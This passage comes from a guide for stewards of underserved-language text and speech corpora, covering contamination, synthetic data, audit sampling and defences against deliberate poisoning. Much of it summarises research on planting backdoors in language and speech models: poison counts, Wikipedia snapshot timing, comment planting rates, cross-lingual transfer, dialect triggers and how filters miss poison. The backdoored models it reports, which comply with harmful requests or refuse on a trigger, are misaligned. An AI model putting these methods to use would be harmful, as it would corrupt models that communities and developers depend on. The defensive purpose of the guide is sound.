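The researchers then trained Llama further on 915 million words of carefully chosen Yiddish, mostly from digitised books, and its share of these words rose to 4.7%. Better data can therefore repair much of the damage, but the result doesn't establish that machine translation caused it, because the new corpus was both cleaner and much larger than the Yiddish part of mC4. A fairer test would be to train two copies of a model on equal amounts of Yiddish, one on text from mC4 and the other on text from the clean collection.

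Researchers have tested repeated training on machine-made English text. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on text the previous one had produced, and the models steadily got worse. The decline was minor when they kept 10% of the original human text in every round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues added each round's output to the existing data instead of replacing that data, and the models did not collapse.

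The second setup is closer to the real web, where old human text mostly stays available. But both experiments began with plenty of good English. Greenlandic had very little human text and few people writing more, so models trained on it could be poor from the first round, even without a downward spiral. Such a spiral is plausible for the smallest languages, but these experiments don't show that one is happening.

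### Leaked test questions

A poor model can score well on a test if its training data included the questions. This risk is greatest in underserved languages because the same few sources supply both training and test material, as with the speech corpora in *PazaBench*.

Katz and colleagues built a translation test from two bilingual Yiddish publications and removed every source document from their training corpus. Another of their tests asks models to find names in sentences from a 2018 copy of the Yiddish Wikipedia. Their training corpus also includes the Yiddish Wikipedia, so their model may have seen some of the sentences, though not the answers. It didn't gain an obvious advantage, since Google's Gemma 2 scored higher on that test.

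Translated tests can leak into training data in a way that is harder to detect. Three of the Yiddish tests are machine translations of well-known English ones, and the Qwen3 model did best on all three. It translated poorly into Yiddish, though, scoring 46.5 on a standard test against 78.5 for Katz and colleagues' model. Qwen3 may reason better than the others, or it may have been trained on copies of the English questions. A search for matching Yiddish sentences would find no overlap in either case.

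A steward can prevent the most obvious leaks of test material into the training data by choosing the test set before releasing anything, and by searching the training data for long runs of words that also appear in the test set. In a corpus of read speech, the training and test sets must have different sentences as well as different speakers, because several people may have read the same sentence. It also helps to keep a small, private test set written by native speakers instead of translated from English.

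### When machine-made data helps

Some machine-made data improves models, so removing all of it would be a mistake. In *Less is More*, Navasardyan, Bughdaryan and colleagues (2026) used it to improve an Armenian embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that a search engine can match questions to documents. They translated titles and posts from the English-language discussion site Reddit with an open model, then discarded pairs whose meaning had drifted, leaving about half of the original two million. The translations were often ungrammatical, and correcting a sample of 100 pairs took around 70 edits per 100 words.

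After training on only 10,000 of these pairs, the model put the right document in its top 20 results for 79% of test questions, up from 58%. The questions came from 185 pairs that the team wrote in Armenian, so the gain wasn't limited to machine-translated text. The average score across all the Armenian tests was about 76, whether the model trained on these pairs or on carefully curated data. The method also worked for Georgian.

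A search model only has to match texts that are about the same thing, which it can do despite bad grammar. A model that writes Armenian would probably copy the mistakes, so this result doesn't justify training a chatbot on the same text.

Ravikumar, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) had less consistent results in *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation*. They took example sentences from grammar books and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash replace words while following the books' grammatical rules. They then trained the same model on the new sentences to translate three languages into English, trying 32 versions of the method for each language. The table uses ChrF++, a score out of 100 for overlap with a human translation.

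| Language | Trained on real sentences only | Average with synthetic data | Best version | Versions that beat real sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalamang (Indonesia) | 12.7 | 14.7 | 21.5 | 75% |
| Tuatschin (Switzerland) | 26.4 | 25.4 | 31.7 | 59% |
| Mandan (United States) | 13.1 | 10.4 | 16.4 | 16% |

The best synthetic training sets look good, but a community wouldn't know in advance which one to choose, and an average one made Mandan translation worse. For Kalamang, putting sections of the grammar book in the model's prompt scored 27.8, better than any of the synthetic sets.

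A steward can accept synthetic text if it keeps the text in a separate, labelled collection and names the tool that produced it. Developers can then use the text only for tasks where it helps. Synthetic text shouldn't go into a test set, because a model could score well by imitating the tool's mistakes.

### Auditing a corpus by sampling

A small team can check a corpus by having native speakers read a random sample. The reviewers first need to agree on what counts as a bad document, such as one that is in the wrong language, machine-translated and unreadable, or spam. They should then test this definition on about 20 practice documents. In the Slovak study, Šuppa and colleagues clarified what counted as junk after their reviewer had assigned 117 of the 255 labels. They had only one reviewer, so they couldn't measure agreement between reviewers.

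Suppose two speakers separately read 100 random documents, several sentences at a time, without seeing the source or each other's labels. They both call 9 documents bad and 81 good. The first reviewer alone rejects 3 more, and the second alone rejects 7 more. They agree on 90 documents out of 100, which sounds excellent, but two people who rarely reject anything will often agree by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

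kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The first reviewer rejected 12% and the second 16%, so chance agreement is 0.12 × 0.16 + 0.88 × 0.84, or about 0.76. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76), or roughly 0.6. That is only moderate agreement, so the reviewers should discuss the ten disputed documents before labelling more. They will often find a real disagreement about dialect or spelling, which the steward has to settle anyway.

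Say a third speaker decides that 3 of the 10 disputed documents are bad, for a total of 12 in 100. The true rate could be some way from 12%. A standard 95% confidence interval for a proportion, the Wilson interval, is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.12, *n* = 100 and *z* = 1.96, the interval runs from 7% to 20%. If the reviewers had found no bad documents, the upper limit would still be 3.7%.

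The steward should set the rejection threshold before anyone sees the results. If it tolerates up to 10% bad documents, a sample of 100 leads to one of three decisions.

| Bad documents in 100 | What the interval shows | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | All below 10% | Accept |
| 5 to 15 | Includes 10% | Review more documents |
| 16 or more | All above 10% | Repair or reject |

Judging a corpus close to the threshold requires checking many documents. If the rate stayed at 12%, the interval after 400 documents would be 9% to 16%, which still includes 10%. Ruling out 10% would take about 1,000 documents. A small team could reasonably stop at 400 and repair any corpus that it still can't show to be below the threshold.

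Ten percent is a judgement call, although Penedo and colleagues used the same figure to decide which languages needed their extra filter. It may be fine for general training text but is far too loose for a test set, where a speaker of the language should check every item.

Random sampling also often misses rare faults. A batch of spam that makes up 0.4% of a corpus has only about a one in three chance of appearing in a sample of 100 documents. The reviewers should also look at some documents from every large source, and at those to which the language identifier gave a low confidence score. They should keep these results out of the overall error rate, because these documents weren't chosen at random.

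When a corpus fails, the bad documents often come from a few websites or suppliers, and removing those may be enough. Reviewers then need to draw a new random sample, since the old one has already guided the repair. Discarding scarce text can be the right decision, even if stewards are reluctant. When Penedo and colleagues trained Swahili models on equal amounts of text, the overall test score rose from 8.8% to 11.6% after they removed the 70% of documents with the lowest identifier scores. Enough Swahili text remained to train on, but for a language with only a few hundred documents, it makes more sense to have a speaker correct the bad ones by hand.

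## Estimating exposure to deliberate poisoning

Deliberate poisoning can be harder to spot than accidental contamination, because an attacker can write fluent text, place it on a respectable site and keep the amount small. Most accidental contamination is easy to recognise once someone looks, because it reads badly or comes from a site that no native speaker would write for. To judge the danger of poisoning, a steward needs to estimate how much poisoned text an attacker could get into the corpus, how much it takes to change a model, and how likely a reviewer is to notice it.

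### What an attacker can reach and want

An attacker can submit material to the pool, tamper with a source the pool draws on, or change a hosted copy. Anyone can contribute to an open platform such as Common Voice. A pool that imports Wikipedia articles also imports any vandalism they contain at the time. A hosted copy is usually the hardest to reach, since access takes a stolen password or a dishonest employee, but an attacker who controls the copy can change every file, including those reviewers have already approved.

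Some attackers would want to plant a claim that the model would repeat to anyone who asked, such as that one brand of seed is better than another. Others would prefer a backdoor, because ordinary users and testers are unlikely to come across the trigger. An attacker might also just want to make the model worse. Developers would probably notice a sudden drop in the quality of an English model, but a Dholuo recogniser that already has a word error rate of 44% could get worse without anyone suspecting sabotage.

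### How many documents a backdoor takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the backdoors they tested needed a nearly constant number of poisoned samples, even as the training data grew. Researchers used to measure poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which implied that a bigger corpus was safer. If an attack needed 0.1% of the data, the attacker would have to write more to poison a bigger corpus.

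The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Larger models normally get more text, so the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's data. Each poisoned document paired a trigger phrase with random gibberish. A successful backdoor made the model write gibberish after the phrase and behave normally otherwise.

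The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though those 250 made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. The success of a different backdoor, which made an existing model switch from English to German, also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model was trained on.

The researchers then fine-tuned models that were already trained, which is closer to how developers use a small pool. In this test, the backdoor made Meta's Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. A developer who mixes a community's corpus into a much larger clean one therefore can't count on the clean data to dilute any poison.

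These results may not extend to more harmful attacks. Gibberish is harmless and easy to measure, and Anthropic, the AI company whose researchers worked on the study, notes that earlier work found more damaging behaviour harder to plant. It is also unclear whether 250 documents would be enough to poison models much larger than 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. When they continued training on clean text alone, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened.

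They also didn't test the effect of repetition. Developers often show a model the same scarce text several times so that a small language isn't outweighed by larger ones. It is plausible but unproven that 60 poisoned documents shown four times work as well as 240 different ones. If they do, the threshold for an underserved language would be much lower than 250 documents.

Anthropic argues that the finding is not especially useful to attackers, because getting text into the training data has always been harder for them than writing enough of it. This is reassuring for a company's private collection, but much less so for a public pool that invites uploads.

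### How much planted text reaches a model

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment posted on someone else's web page would end up in training data. The researchers replaced real comments with their own in a local copy of pages from Common Crawl, then ran the pages through an open pipeline that developers use to prepare English text. They posted nothing on live sites.

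| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives the conversion from web page to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes general rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

The last three steps together let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them. Multiplying the rates for the whole chain gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%.

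The 0.13% chance is for a random page, and most pages have no comment section. About 4% of successfully posted comments would get through. At 0.13%, planting 250 documents would require attempts on about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. The real chance could be well below their estimate, since many sites block bots. In a separate count, fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments let people post without an account.

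An attacker must not only get text into the training data but also have it change the model's behaviour. Graf and colleagues also trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that included statements favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often each model preferred new statements favouring the same company. With no planted text, a model should score close to 50%. The table shows the results when planted text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, the word fragments that a model processes.

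| Model | Clean | Poisoned | Clean, after instruction tuning | Poisoned, after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | 55.3% | 73.9% | 56.5% | 63.9% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 52.5% | 71.5% | 51.3% | 54.0% |

Instruction tuning is the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the larger model, it removed most of the planted preference, leaving a difference of less than two answers out of 60, which could easily be chance. But 1.3 billion parameters is tiny for a current language model, and speech recognisers don't normally go through instruction tuning, so we can't assume it would remove the effects of a poisoned speech corpus.

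Exposure also depends on the kind of poison. Some developers have an AI model rewrite web text in better prose before they train on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this, only about 1% of planted gibberish survived, compared with 65% of planted claims about companies. Rewriting would therefore often remove the type of backdoor used in the 250-document experiment but usually let a fluent falsehood through.

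### Re-estimating the figure for another language

The 0.13% applies only to English corpora built in roughly this way. The English filter discards any page that is probably not in English, so a comment on a Swahili page would almost never reach the corpus that Graf and colleagues studied. Someone building a Swahili corpus would use a Swahili filter, and the other numbers would change too. Swahili sites may have more or fewer comment sections. Rules about word length that suit English could discard good Swahili pages, and there may be no quality filter for Swahili.

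Suppose a developer keeps the general rules, has no quality filter, and uses a language filter that accepts 90% of the remaining pages in the target language. If the other shares stayed the same, the chance would be 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.288 × 0.9, or 0.63%, nearly five times the English figure. If the filter accepted only 10% of those pages, the chance would be 0.07%, about half the English figure. The chance could therefore be higher or lower than for English, and a steward has to measure each step to find out which.

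The number of pages matters as well as the rate. If only 10,000 pages existed in the language and an attacker tried to poison every one, a rate of 0.63% would put 63 poisoned pages in the corpus. An attacker who needed more would have to publish new pages.

Graf and colleagues suggest that smaller languages may be easier to saturate in this way, though they didn't measure it. The content farm that supplied about an eighth of the Slovak words in FineWeb2 is good evidence for their suggestion. Kikuyu has far less text online than Slovak, so a much smaller farm could supply the same share of its words.

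### Wikipedia snapshots

Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes. But developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, and a snapshot taken before the vandalism is undone keeps it permanently. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) used public edit histories, without making any edits, to estimate what share of articles someone could alter by timing edits to the snapshots.

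"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" estimates that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles in a snapshot used for training. Across 35 other language editions, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the editions were easier to poison than English. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so an attacker can more easily predict when the snapshot will reach a given article.

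Carlini and colleagues stress that rates this high are unlikely to happen, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans abusive accounts. The percentages are best read as the chance that one well-timed edit would survive. They come from fairly large editions of Wikipedia. The researchers had to leave out Tagalog, a language of the Philippines with tens of millions of speakers, because it had too little data to analyse.

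In the smallest Wikipedia editions, the timing of an attack hardly matters. A planted falsehood would presumably have lasted as long on the Greenlandic Wikipedia as its unintelligible articles did, and every snapshot taken in that time would have included it. Because so much of the training data in small languages comes from Wikipedia, an attack there would also affect a larger share of a model's data in that language than the same attack would in English.

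### Translation data

A translation corpus consists of pairs of sentences that should have the same meaning. An attacker can poison the corpus by pairing a word with the wrong translation. In *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a system to translate between English and five Asian languages, using almost 99 million sentence pairs. They added 1,024 poisoned pairs to the Malay–Javanese data, with planted errors such as translating the Malay word for tea as "coffee".

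The wrong word appeared in 14% to 40% of Malay–Javanese test sentences that contained a trigger, depending on the method. It also appeared in 13% to 20% of Indonesian–English ones, although the researchers had not altered any Indonesian–English data. Malay and Indonesian share much of their vocabulary, so the system applied what it had learned from one to the other.

Two standard filters, a language identifier and a check that the two sentences have similar meanings, were little help. Wang and colleagues used each to discard the lowest-scoring 20% of sentence pairs. Discarding pairs at random would have kept 80% of the poison. The filters kept between 51% and nearly 100%, depending on the filter and the type of poison, and more than 90% in four of the six combinations. In those four, the poisoned pairs scored better than ordinary clean ones. For the low-resource language pair, inserting random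 words tended to raise the similarity score, which did not happen for better-resourced language pairs.

A test of overall quality would have missed the attack too. For two of the three types of poison, the system's scores on clean sentences stayed the same or rose slightly. The third type lowered the Malay–Javanese score from 16.0 to 11.2, but the average across all language pairs did not change.

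Wang and colleagues concede that Malay–Javanese isn't truly a low-resource pair. They used it as a stand-in because they couldn't get enough data for a real one. The filters would probably do no better in a language with less text.

### Whether backdoors spread between languages

If backdoors spread easily between languages, an attacker could use a small pool to attack models that everyone uses. A community's model could also pick up a backdoor from English or French data that the community's reviewers never saw. The main studies of chatbots disagree about how much backdoors spread between languages.

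He, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *TUBA* that backdoors planted in one or two languages transferred strongly to others. They took 5,000 examples of instructions and answers in each of twelve languages and poisoned 20% of the examples in the chosen languages. Poisoning one language this way affects 1.7% of all the data. The backdoors made the model insult the user, refuse a reasonable request or promote an airline. For testing, the researchers translated the trigger sentence into each language.

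After training on poisoned Portuguese and Vietnamese examples, the open model BLOOM produced the insult in 71% of triggered tests on average, and in more than 98% of those in English, French and Chinese. OpenAI's GPT-4o was even more susceptible. After training on poisoned examples in French or Chinese alone, it refused triggered requests in over 99% of tests across the twelve languages.

He et al. also report a success rate of 99% across 26 languages, including Yoruba. However, the instruction and trigger stayed in French or Chinese and only the language of the answer changed, so the result doesn't show whether a Yoruba speaker could set off the backdoor by writing in Yoruba.

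Beniwal, Panda and Singh (2025), in *Char-mander Buse mBackdoor!*, got much more varied results. They taught three models to label neutral text as toxic whenever it contained a meaningless trigger, poisoning one of six languages at a time. Their headline averages of 72%, 18% and 13% include the poisoned language, which the table separates from the other five.

| Model | Success in the poisoned language | Success in the other five languages |
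|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemma 7B | 98% | 66% |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 11% |
| Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B | 75% | 1% |

The choice of model seems to matter most in explaining the disagreement. Gemma and Aya were trained on the same poisoned examples, yet the backdoor spread widely in one and hardly at all in the other. TUBA's results for BLOOM are consistent with this, since transfer was generally weakest to German, Russian, Japanese, Korean and Thai, none of which was in BLOOM's original training data. The amount of poison doesn't explain the disagreement, because Beniwal and colleagues poisoned 3.3% of the data, a larger share than in TUBA's single-language tests.

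The direction of transfer also seems to matter. When the researchers poisoned Gemma's English data, the backdoor worked in 93% of Hindi tests, but when they poisoned the Hindi data, it worked in about 1% of tests in the other languages. Neither study poisoned a truly underserved language. If such languages behave like Hindi, poison in a small chatbot corpus would mostly harm speakers of that corpus's language, who would also be exposed to poison in English data. The translation results are an exception, probably because Malay and Indonesian are so similar.

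None of this is settled for current models. He et al. found that the rate of backdoor transfer from Chinese to other languages rose from 89% in GPT-3.5 to nearly 100% in GPT-4o. They conclude that models that connect languages better also spread backdoors better. Newer models handle small languages much better than these two did, so the risk may have grown.

Poisoning can also affect a single dialect. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) fine-tuned Llama models on ordinary instructions plus a few in African American English paired with toxic, stereotyped answers. When 1% of the data was poisoned, about 40 of roughly 4,000 examples, the smaller of two models became markedly more toxic in response to prompts in that dialect. Responses to standard English prompts hardly changed. The dialect itself was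 the trigger, so there was no strange word for a reviewer to find. A Dholuo project that tested its model only in the most widely used dialect could miss similar harm in others.

### Speech recordings

Many pools for underserved languages consist mainly of speech, and there is less research on poisoning them. *GhostWord* (2026) is the study closest to a real pool because it uses Common Voice recordings, in English and Lithuanian. In each poisoned clip, a sound lasting about 0.4 seconds plays over one word, and only that word is wrong in the transcript. After training, the sound made speech recognisers write the attacker's word instead of the real one in 89.3% of tests on average. The recognisers included Whisper and MMS, which developers have already adapted to Dholuo and isiXhosa. Methods for removing the backdoor cut its success rate to 29.1% but raised the word error rate from 21.5% to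 45.0%.

Many earlier speech backdoors gave every poisoned clip the same false transcript, which a simple search for duplicates would find. A single changed word is much harder to spot and could do more damage. For example, a recogniser that swapped the names of two medicines would still produce a fluent sentence.

In *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*, Xin, Lyu and Ma (2023) used everyday sounds such as rain and birdsong as triggers. The task was easier, since the models only had to tell ten spoken words apart. The attack worked more than 90% of the time when 2% of the clips were poisoned, and nearly always at 5%. In one version, they added the background sound but left every label correct, so a reviewer comparing each recording with its transcript would find nothing wrong. This version required more poisoned clips, but on one of the two models the success rate still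 passed 90% when they poisoned 5% of the data, or about 1,000 clips.

One person can contribute about 2% of a small speech pool. DhoNam's 59 speakers recorded 26,091 clips, an average of about 440 each, or 1.7% of the corpus. A steward therefore can't assume that an attacker would need many accomplices. These figures don't show that one speaker could plant a backdoor, however, because recognising unrestricted speech is very different from classifying ten words.

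Huang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning*, worked with Arabic, French, Mandarin and English recordings and used artificial speech as the trigger. The attacks' average success rates ranged from 53% for Mandarin to 96% for Arabic. But 60% of the clips in the training sets were poisoned, so these results are weak evidence about a pool, because an attacker who controlled that much of a corpus could do almost anything to it.

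### Looking for real attacks

All of these are laboratory experiments, but Carlini and colleagues looked for one kind of real attack, on image datasets that list web addresses instead of storing the pictures. Anyone can buy an expired address and choose what later users download from it. In 2023, control of 0.01% of the images in a collection of 400 million would have cost $60.

Researchers searched for web addresses where both the owner and the pictures had changed. They found none in one of the two collections they checked and a single suspicious case in the other, which turned out to be a speculator showing advertisements. This is mildly reassuring, but the search covered only one method of attack, and the latest download they examined was from August 2022. A pool that stores its own files isn't exposed to this method.

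Even if someone found bad data in a language pool, such as the synthesized voices in the Russian part of Common Voice, it would be hard to confirm that the data was part of an attack. A well-made backdoor would be even harder to confirm. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that attacks are rare.

### Estimating exposure for a small pool

A steward can roughly estimate the exposure from each route by multiplying the number of items one person could plausibly submit by the share that would get in. Suppose a community is building a text corpus of 50,000 documents from uploads, Wikipedia articles and web pages. The numbers of attempts in the table are guesses, which a steward should replace with its own.

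| Route | Attempts | Share that gets in | Poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One contributor's uploads | 600 | 90%, if reviewers check only language and spelling | 540 |
| Wikipedia edition with active editors | 500 | 8.2%, the median in Carlini and colleagues | 41 |
| Wikipedia edition with almost no editors | 500 | 100%, if nobody undoes the edits | 500 |
| Comments on web pages | 10,000 | 0.13%, from Graf and colleagues | 13 |

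Only the uploads and the neglected Wikipedia edition pass 250 documents. The exact totals depend on the guesses, but the differences between routes are large enough that the steward should worry much more about its own upload page than about web comments. The calculation doesn't work for a hosted copy, because one intrusion could change any number of documents.

Now suppose someone does get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus, where they make up 0.5% of the total. If a reviewer reads *n* documents at random, the chance that at least one of them is poisoned is about:

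1 − (1 − 0.005)^*n*

For a reviewer who reads 600 documents, this chance is 95%. At one minute per document, the reading takes ten hours. The next table shows how many documents a reviewer would have to read for the same chance in larger and smaller collections. The web-scale example contains roughly as much text as was used to train the 13-billion-parameter model, if a document averages 1,000 tokens.

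| Collection | Documents | Share poisoned | Sample needed | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very small pool | 5,000 | 5% | 60 | 1 hour |
| The example corpus | 50,000 | 0.5% | 600 | 10 hours |
| The Slovak part of FineWeb2 | 26.5 million | 0.0009% | 316,000 | 2.5 years of full-time work |
| Web-scale corpus | 260 million | 0.0001% | 3.1 million | 25 years of full-time work |

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 250 poisoned documents, a reviewer would need to read a random sample of about 1.2% of the collection, whatever its size. For a pool of 50,000 documents, that is about 600, which one volunteer can read, but the same check is impractical for a web-scale corpus. Small size, usually a weakness for a pool, is an advantage here. If the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays roughly constant, as Souly and colleagues found, an attacker can't use fewer in a smaller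 corpus.

The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every poisoned document they read. A page that turns into gibberish is easy to notice, but a fluent article with one false sentence about a vaccine is much harder to catch. If reviewers recognise only half of the poisoned documents they read, the chance of catching at least one in a sample of 600 falls from 95% to 78%. If they recognise one in ten, it falls to 26%, and they would have to read about 6,000 documents to bring it back to 95%. The recognition rate could be close to zero for a recording with a correct transcript and nothing odd about it except the sound of rain.

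An attacker may also need far fewer than 250 documents. That figure comes from tests of one harmless behaviour in models trained from scratch, while roughly 40 examples were enough to make a small model more toxic towards one dialect. If 40 documents in a corpus of 50,000 were poisoned, a reviewer who could recognise every one would still have only a 38% chance of finding any in a random sample of 600.

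Finally, a reviewer can find poisoned documents without recognising them as an attack. A sample of 600 would contain about three of the 250 poisoned documents. If 10% of the corpus is ordinary junk, which might be acceptable for general training text, the sample would also contain about 60 junk documents. A reviewer who only counts bad documents would probably include the three with the junk and approve the corpus.

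## Checking contributions and releases for tampering

Random sampling can miss an attack or fail to distinguish it from ordinary bad data, so a steward needs checks at several points, from account creation to model training on the release, rather than one strong check. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested defences built for one stage of fine-tuning against attacks on other stages, and the defences rarely worked.

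### Accounts and contributor limits

The easiest defence is to cap how much of the pool one person can supply. Without a cap, a few people tend to supply most of it. Jahani, Dawodi and Baktash (2026), in *From Scarcity to Scale*, calculated a Gini coefficient of 0.941 for the Pashto part of Common Voice, where 0 means everyone contributes equally and 1 means one person contributes everything. They worry mainly that models will be trained on too few voices. But someone who took over one of the busiest accounts could also do far more damage than someone who took over the account of an average speaker, who has about 103 validated clips.

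A cap on each contributor's share can't be lower than an equal share. With 59 speakers, DhoNam could not have set a cap below 1.7% per speaker. A pool with 1,000 contributors could set it at 0.5% and still let enthusiasts contribute more than an equal share. The steward can hold back clips above the limit and release them as the pool grows, rather than discard them.

Caps on each person's contributions fail if one person can open ten accounts. Asking for identity documents, as AfriVoices-KE did, makes that harder, but it shuts out refugees, older villagers who never registered and anyone afraid of giving a name. It also creates a list of names that could leak. A recruiter or local organisation could instead vouch for people without documents. New speakers could start with a limit of 50 clips, which would rise as reviewers accepted their work.

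A patient attacker could build up a good record before tampering with the data. *ANML*, a method that gives more weight to contributors with better credentials, had this weakness. On small wine and breast cancer datasets, *ANML* (2026) reports that about 99% of the selected samples were clean, compared with 81% to 85% for a method that ignored credentials. Nearly all of that advantage disappeared when attackers successfully faked their credentials.

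### Peer validation

Common Voice volunteers listen to a clip and vote on whether it matches the written sentence. According to the project's README, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, a clip is validated once it has at least two votes and more are for than against. A volunteer explains in the forum thread *How does validating/ voting work, exactly?* that two matching votes decide the result, and a third reviewer decides if the first two disagree. If many people review at once, a clip can collect extra votes and end in a tie, which the software that builds the release treats as a rejection.

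Let *q* be the chance that any one vote approves a bad clip, because the reviewer is colluding with the uploader or clicking "yes" without listening. The clip passes if the first two reviewers approve it, or if they split and the third approves it:

chance of passing = *q*² + 2*q*(1 − *q*) × *q* = 3*q*² − 2*q*³

| Share of votes that approve any bad clip | Passes under two out of three | Passes if two reviewers must both approve | Passes if three must all approve |
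|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 9.0% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% |

Honest reviewers also let bad clips through by mistake. If 10% of reviewers collude and the others miss one bad clip in ten, the chance that a reviewer approves a bad clip, *q*, is 19%, and about 9.5% of bad clips pass review.

The formula assumes that reviewers get clips at random and vote independently. It also depends on the share of votes rather than the share of people, so two friends who review every evening could control most decisions in a small language. A steward can make such control harder by assigning clips at random, barring people from judging their own recordings and flagging pairs who vote together unusually often. Mixing in clips with known answers will expose reviewers who approve everything.

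Stricter voting stops more bad clips, but it also rejects more good ones. Suppose reviewers wrongly reject 5% of good clips in the main dialect and 30% in a dialect they seldom hear. Under the two-out-of-three rule, the pool loses 0.7% of the good clips in the main dialect and 21.6% of those in the other. If two reviewers must both approve each clip, those losses rise to 10% and 51%.

Extra votes are also hard to get. In the forum thread *Sentence Approval Upvotes*, the organiser of a small Swahili group reports having approved almost 1,000 sentences for people to read aloud, fewer than 200 of which had gone live. Sentences also need two approvals, and there were too few other reviewers to give the second.

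Voting can only catch faults that reviewers look for. Mozilla Common Voice's 2026 datasheets define an up-vote as one person's judgement that the audio matches the text. A poisoned clip with the sound of rain and a correct transcript meets that definition, and so does a synthetic voice reading the right sentence. Libra, the forum user who complained about the Russian recordings in *Low Quality Russian Script Speech dataset. Synthesized voices*, checked 100 to 200 clips and estimated that 40% to 50% were synthetic. Mozilla's staff replied that reviewers should vote no on such clips, but an earlier user had assumed that the artificial voices were there on purpose. For faults like these, *q* can be close to 1 until the instructions mention them.

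### Automatic filters

The filters developers use to remove low-quality data are poor at finding deliberate errors. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, studied Poison Fountain, a service that opponents of AI use to feed crawlers fluent text and plausible code containing deliberate mistakes. Human annotators found faults in 66.5% of a sample of its code. Yet 93.6% of the code passed a public filtering pipeline, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code. A classifier that rates the educational value of web pages scored Poison Fountain's text slightly higher than normal curated web text.

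Outside the laboratory, Zhang and colleagues found 14 Poison Fountain documents in Common Crawl's archives for the first half of 2026. Although that number is tiny and the service targets AI developers in general rather than any one language, deliberate poison has reached a collection that many developers use to build their corpora.

Quality filters catch crude attacks. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), a standard quality classifier flagged every poisoned text, but the researchers had not tried to disguise them. Filters based on *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, have done much worse. They work only when poisoned text is harder to predict than clean text. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), the poisoned questions were easier to predict, so a filter that removed hard-to-predict text removed mostly clean questions. *Thought-Transfer* (2026)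 reports a filter that discarded a larger share of the clean examples than of the poisoned ones.

Purpose-built detectors can be far better. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, look at how a model's weights would change if it trained on one example. They take the 16 strongest directions of that change, express each one's strength as a share *p* of the total, and calculate:

score = −(sum of *p* × log *p*) / log 16

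The score is near 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. Poisoned examples tend to score higher than clean ones. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to poisoned examples training the model on both the normal task and the link between trigger and response. The method found every poisoned example in every test, but on its worst dataset, nearly half of the examples it discarded were clean. GraCeFul, an older method, missed about 11% of the poisoned examples on that dataset but discarded no clean ones.

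Two other new detectors did well, *SCR* (2026) on images and *TraceGuard* (2026) on data that combines several media. The least encouraging result comes from a setting much closer to a public pool. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) added poisoned questions to a collection of contributed questions, and the best existing filter they tried missed most of the poisoned ones.

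| Filter | Data | Poison caught | Clean data wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SCR* | Images | At least 98% | Under 2% on average |
| *TraceGuard* | Several media | 98.4% | 5.4% |
| GradSentry, from Zhao and colleagues | English questions and answers | 100% | From almost none to about 10% |
| Best filter in Furukawa and Oprea | Contributed maths and coding questions | 39% | About 1%, if 2% of the data was poisoned |
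| Perplexity, in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | English test questions | 2.8% on one set | Up to 5% |
| Perplexity, in *Thought-Transfer* | Written reasoning steps | 15% | 18% |

The high scores deserve some suspicion because researchers usually test a new detector on attacks they already know about. The older detectors tested alongside TraceGuard caught between 7% and 47% of the poison on average.

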